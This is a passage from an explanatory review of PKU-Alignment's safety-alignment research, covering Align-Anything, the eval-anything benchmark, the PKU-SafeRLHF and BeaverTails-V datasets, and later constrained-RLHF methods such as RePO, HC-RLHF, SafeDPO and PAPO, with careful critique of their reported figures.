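| Video-ChatGPT (video questions) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| AIR-Bench (audio questions) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Language feedback did better in all 18 comparisons. Some differences are tiny, and the table has no error bars, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

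The paper's headline figure is much less convincing. Ji and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.83 times over ordinary RLHF, but this figure compares how much the models gained from training rather than their final scores. On video questions, DPO gained 0.02 points on a five-point scale without language feedback and 0.28 with it, a ratio of 14. The scores have only two decimal places, so rounding alone could put the true ratio between about 9 and 28. On MIA-Bench, PPO improved the smaller LLaVA model by 9.79 points without language feedback and 11.44 with it. The difference in points is larger here, but the ratio is only 1.2 because the gain without language feedback was already large.

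In three of the 18 comparisons, ordinary training made the model worse, so the ratio is meaningless. The other 15 ratios have a median of about 2 and an average of 3.7, which falls to 2.1 without the two largest. "Roughly twice the gain, with wide variation" would be a fairer summary than 5.83 times.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the critiques. The pairs made with language feedback use the model's own answers, while most of the ordinary pairs use answers from a mixture of other models. A model may learn more from corrections to its own mistakes, whatever form the feedback takes. For mixed text and images, however, Chameleon wrote all the answers in the original dataset too, and language feedback still helped, though only slightly with DPO. A fuller test would have included ordinary rankings of each model's own answers.

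Ji and colleagues also conclude that the method works better on stronger models, citing the larger LLaVA's greater gains. The larger model gained more in three of four comparisons, but the smaller one gained more with PPO on MIA-Bench. Two sizes of one model are not enough to establish a trend.

A stronger practical result is that the method worked with fewer annotations. The team trained critics on 25%, 50% and 75% as much language feedback as there were ordinary labels, then used each critic to make the same number of preference pairs. DPO on these pairs still beat DPO on the ordinary ones. This does not show that the method is cheaper, because writing a critique takes longer than choosing between two answers.

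The experiments trained separate models, each for one or two kinds of task, although the paper's title refers to "all-modality models". Ji and colleagues explain that no open any-to-any model was available. They therefore could not test whether feedback on images, for example, makes the same model better or worse with audio. They also left out video and audio generation. The method needs a model that can read and act on a critique, which many specialized generators cannot do.

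### The eval-anything benchmark

The team built a benchmark called eval-anything to test whether a model can combine modalities, since testing each one separately does not show this. Its first part has 164 questions, each with a picture or video and a sound. In one example, a person looks frightened and a dog is barking, and the model needs both clues to explain what is happening. Ten people answered each question and listed key words for what they saw and heard. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, using the human answers as a guide.

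The second part tests generation by measuring how well each output follows instructions, whether the model chooses suitable modalities, and whether the outputs fit together. For the choice of modalities, 25 people voted on the best combination for each of 100 prompts.

For each pair of modalities, the scoring formula averages the two instruction-following scores and multiplies the result by a consistency score. It then adds the three results and multiplies the total by a selection factor, which measures how well the model's choices matched the votes. GPT-4o scored 9.51 for text, 9.70 for images and 6.64 for audio, with consistency scores of 0.51 (text and image), 0.56 (text and audio) and 0.67 (image and audio). The three results add up to 14.9, and its selection factor of 0.266 reduces this to 3.96.

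In 2024, GPT-4o had the best generation score and Gemini 1.5 Pro the best understanding score, at 6.11. Both results are weak evidence about current models, and the generation scores were unreliable even then. The models wrote instructions for separate image and audio generators rather than generating every output themselves, and the image scores were between 9.30 and 9.70 for every model, including the weakest. When the team replaced the image generator with a video generator, GPT-4o's score fell from 3.96 to 2.33, below that of the small text-only Llama 3.1.

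The consistency scores come from a judge model that the team trained on 5,000 human preferences. It agreed with people 66.4% of the time, about as often as the team's annotators agreed with each other on some tasks. That is too low to support fine distinctions between models. For image and audio, the judge scored all seven models between 0.65 and 0.70.

A newer test suggests that models still had difficulty choosing the right modality in 2026. For *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) wrote 893 prompts that call for text, images, audio, video, documents or some combination. A request to be talked through an omelet recipe, for instance, calls for audio. The main score measures whether a model returns the right kinds of output, not their quality. Of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 34.9 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest,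 at 15.6. Most of the models answered in text even when another format was clearly better.

Much of the problem was that models lacked the right tools. When Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, the models produced 71% of the expected outputs in a form that could be graded. An AI judge agreed with people on 70.8% of the grades. The tasks are too different to call this an improvement on the eval-anything judge, but automatic grading of mixed outputs was still unreliable.

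Models have changed more in the inputs they accept. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Omni, released in March 2025, is a single model that takes text, images, audio and video, though it answers only in text and speech. By September 2026, the evaluations in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) also covered longer tasks in which the model uses tools to search for evidence in sound and video. Researchers could now repeat many of the Align-Anything experiments on one model instead of five.

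## Newer data, image models and rival methods (2024–2026)

In 2024 the team released PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with more detailed safety labels than BeaverTails, and in 2025 it extended Safe RLHF to models that take images. Other researchers have since used the data, checked some of the labels and proposed changes to Safe RLHF, mostly because the method limits only the average harmfulness score of a model's answers.

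### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels. The labels cover 19 categories of harm, including some that BeaverTails lacked, such as copyright and environmental damage. The dataset also has 166,800 preference pairs. Some annotations rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while others give one overall preference.

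Unsafe answers also have a severity level. Minor harm is short-lived and people can recover from it without help. Moderate harm is usually illegal and calls for a government or professional response. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. The team used these levels to train a content filter, but the cost model in its Safe RLHF experiments learned from plain safe-or-unsafe labels.

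The team's fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B generated 63.6% of the prompts, and a version of WizardLM without safety training generated another 14.0%. Using models made it easy to cover every category and severity level, but the prompts may not resemble what real users ask. Smaller Llama-based models generated the answers, and at least 28 annotators labeled them with help from AI.

The team then repeated its comparison of separate and single preferences on three generations of Alpaca. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

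| Starting model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better in every comparison, although the harmlessness gain on Alpaca1 was negligible. As in the earlier BeaverTails test, the training algorithm changed along with the labels. The team used ordinary RLHF for the single preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so the results support the combination of separate labels and Safe RLHF, not the labels alone.

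Outside checks suggest that users should be careful with the labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to screen 43,452 pairs from the dataset, and it classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. The harmlessness ranking picks the safer of two answers, and both may be harmful, so this figure is not an error rate. But ordinary DPO on these pairs will often train a model to prefer a harmful answer. Only 16% of the pairs passed a filter that required the preferred answer to be safe and the rejected one to be unsafe.

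Some labels look wrong. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate to steal gas. The answer labeled safe discusses where to hide the plate, while the one labeled unsafe gives no advice.

Other disagreements arise because safety rules differ. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging safety under different written policies, found that some PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped under a stricter policy. Most of the flipped labels were for borderline answers containing neutral facts that someone could use to cause harm. Having people relabel the data would show more clearly how many labels are simply mistakes.

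### Safe RLHF for models that take images

Images give users another way to get harmful answers, because a question such as "How do I make this?" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the picture. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built BeaverTails-V, a dataset in which the image matters. They collected pictures from the search engine Yandex for 20 categories of harm, had a model write eight questions about each one, and gathered answers from several other models. Each pair of answers has severity labels and separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF-V* defends using GPT-4o instead of human annotators, so AI probably did much of the labeling.

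To check that the images mattered, the team asked Qwen2-VL-7B the same questions with and without them. Unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without images to 27.6% with them. In SPA-VL, an existing dataset, they rose only from 4.0% to 10.8%.

The training method is close to the original, with a reward model, a cost model and a moving weight λ on the cost. But training was unstable, and letting λ move freely could make the model collapse. The team therefore added what it calls a budget bound, which is a ceiling on λ:

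λ(new) = λ + α · (average cost − b), kept between 0 and λ_max

Here b is the cost limit and α sets the size of each step. In the training run the team plotted, λ quickly hit the ceiling and stayed there while the model became safer. It then rose and fell as the cost hovered around the limit, before dropping to zero. At the ceiling, the method works like a fixed penalty, so a ceiling set too low could leave the model permanently above the cost limit.

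The moving weight still seems to have been useful. With fixed weights, results on Qwen2-VL-7B depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With a moving weight, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both ended near 70%, whatever the starting value.

Ji and colleagues report that Safe RLHF-V improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. GPT-4o compared answers from the trained and original models, so the safety figure does not mean that the model gave 34.2% fewer harmful answers. A win rate of 50% meant no change, and the average win rates across three models and five test sets were 68% for safety and 72% for helpfulness. The reported figures are probably relative gains, since a win rate of 67% is 34% higher than one of 50%. They are closest to the results for one of the three models, LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose relative gains were 33.4% and 34.3%.

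More impressively, both win rates were above 50% for every model on every test set. But training for safety alone often produced safer models. On BeaverTails-V, for instance, PPO with only the safety labels gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a 96% safety win rate, compared with 58% for Safe RLHF-V. Developers who care much more about safety than helpfulness might reasonably prefer the simpler method.

The team also trained a filter, Beaver-Guard-V, to catch harmful questions and answers. The version with two labels, safe and unsafe, wrongly flagged 47% of safe examples, compared with 71% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision on the same test. The paper calls the 47% rate low, which is true only by that comparison. A version trained on the graded severity labels wrongly flagged 20%, but it missed 13% of harmful examples rather than 7%, so some of the improvement came from being more lenient. Its overall accuracy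 was still higher, at 85% compared with 78%.

After a false alarm, the system can prompt the model for another answer instead of refusing. After up to five rounds of filtering and rewriting, the models' safety improved by an average of 40.9%. Each false alarm still takes time and computing power, and a guard that misinterprets a harmless question may reject every new answer to it.

### Safe on average

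The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits the average cost. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Ninety have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +10:

(90 × −5 + 10 × 10) / 100 = −3.5

If the limit on average cost is −3, the model passes even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. Training may not fix this by itself, because lowering a safe answer's cost from −5 to −6 reduces the average as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from +10 to +9.

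Dai and colleagues limited only the average across answers because a limit on every answer is hard to enforce. Later researchers have looked for better approximations of a per-answer limit.

Xiyue Peng and colleagues call the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), which is zero for every safe answer, so very safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones. In the example above, only the ten harmful answers contribute to the average, which becomes 1 instead of −3.5.

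In practice, RePO sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains only for helpfulness on the safe answers and uses the same weighted mix of reward and cost as Safe RLHF on the unsafe ones. The weight λ rises whenever unsafe answers appear, up to a maximum, and never falls.

To demonstrate the problem, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Training it with a limit on average cost still left many unsafe answers, while RePO reduced them. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that runs DPO for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

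| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
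| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows illustrate the objection. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average cost was far below zero, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of the answers unsafe. GPT-4 mostly judged answers to different prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable, but RePO came first in both.

The Llama comparison is fairer because the Alpaca-7B comparison used Beaver-v1 as its Safe RLHF model, which came from the first of three training rounds and had the loosest cost limit. RePO also depends more than Safe RLHF on the cost model's zero point correctly separating safe answers from harmful ones. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, RePO trains on that answer's helpfulness alone.

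Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. A model might meet the limit on the answers sampled in training but exceed it on new ones. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety margin during training:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit, and K is larger when there are fewer samples or when the developer wants more confidence. After training, the method tests the model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on its true average cost. It returns the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

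This does not solve the problem of averages. In the 100-answer example, the standard deviation is 4.5. If a test of 4,000 answers had the same mix, the 90% upper bound on the average would be

−3.5 + 1.28 × 4.5 / √4000 ≈ −3.4

and the model would pass with a limit of −3. The training margin does discourage widely spread costs, which may reduce harmful answers indirectly, but the guarantee itself concerns only the average.

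In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. In another experiment, with one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29% of the time, with the rest tied.

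Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings and left out the classification term that makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Their guarantee that cost stays below zero is therefore weak evidence that responses are safe. Restoring the term would be an easy improvement. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which is unlikely once people start looking for ways around the model's training.

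Newer work looks at the worst answers directly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the full range of costs before and after training, and trains the model to make high-cost answers less likely than they were in the starting model. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies the same problem in simulated control tasks, including the team's own Safety-Gymnasium. It measures the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which would be +10 in the example above. Standard algorithms often met the average limit but greatly exceeded it in these worst cases. Controlling the worst cases worked where the agent could reliably be both safe and successful, but it sometimes destroyed performance. It is an open question whether language models face the same trade-off, though they can usually give a safe and useful answer to an ordinary request.

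### Methods without reinforcement learning

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also takes a lot of compute, because developers must train three models. Several groups have tried to get a similar result with DPO.

SafeDPO is one of the simplest. According to *BSO* (2026), which proposes a related method, SafeDPO starts with ordinary preference pairs and safe-or-unsafe labels. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them. In the earlier example of a user who wants to become a serial killer, the refusal would become the preferred answer. DPO can then run almost as usual, without a separate scoring model. SafeDPO can optionally add an extra push on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

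Swapping cannot help when both answers are unsafe, which is common in the team's data. It also doesn't let developers set a cost limit. Two other methods, CDPO and CAN, keep the idea of a limit by combining reward and cost into one score and using it to relabel the pairs. But they need reward and cost models, which gives up some of the savings.

SACPO's results in the table above suggest that DPO-based methods can be less dependable. GPT-4 rated SACPO's Alpaca model safer than Beaver-v1, but on Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO barely improved on the starting model. Researchers are still developing this approach, and *Suan* (2026) builds partly on SafeDPO's loss.

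### How others use the data

Two papers from October 2026 show that the datasets remain useful with much newer models and algorithms. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes a way to train reward models when many preference labels are wrong and only a few are known to be right. The paper trains reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and uses them to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. On FFT, one of three safety tests, correcting for label errors raised Qwen3-8B's score by 79.5% over training without correction. This is good evidence that label errors affect the final model, but it does not measure how many errors the original dataset contains.

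The second paper, *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026), uses BeaverTails-V and challenges the way Safe RLHF-V combines helpfulness and safety. It works with advantages, which measure how much better or worse an outcome is than the model's usual performance. If part of an answer has a helpfulness advantage of +2 and a safety advantage of −1, the sum is +1, so training makes a less safe answer more likely. In Safe RLHF, the result depends on the safety weight λ. Training still favors the answer when λ is 1 but counts against it when λ is 3.

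Their method, PAPO, makes safety the primary goal. When the two advantages have opposite signs, it calculates

A = A_safety · [1 − tanh(|A_help| / |A_safety|)]

The expression in brackets is always between 0 and 1, so helpfulness can weaken the safety signal but never reverse it. In the example, A is about −0.04, so training no longer rewards the unsafe choice but barely discourages it. PAPO therefore preserves the order of priorities but does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

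Yuan and colleagues trained on about 30,000 BeaverTails-V pairs and kept most of the Safe RLHF-V setup, including an Align-Anything instruction dataset that helps preserve the model's general abilities. They report that PAPO made Qwen2-VL-7B safer than Safe RLHF-V did, with competitive helpfulness. Most of their experiments concern mathematics and tool use, and they present the safety results only as charts.

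### The codebases in 2026

Both codebases were still public in 2026, but their dated updates are older. According to a copy of the Align-Anything README on ecosyste.ms, on March 31, 2025 the team moved its evaluation code to a separate repository called eval-anything and improved installation on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Align-Anything's documentation was still online in July 2026. The later dated releases for safe-rlhf include the Beaver-v2 files from April 2024.

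In late July 2026, PKU-Alignment's GitHub page listed safe-rlhf with about 1,600 stars and 133 forks (copies made by other users). Align-Anything had about 4,700 stars in May, according to beam's *PKU-Alignment/align-anything*, a page on a site that tracks AI software. Stars are a weak sign of use, since people can star a project without running it. Reuse in research papers is better evidence. Chittepu and colleagues took some of their test prompts from the safe-rlhf repository, and Yuan and colleagues relied on the official Safe RLHF-V code for many of their training settings.
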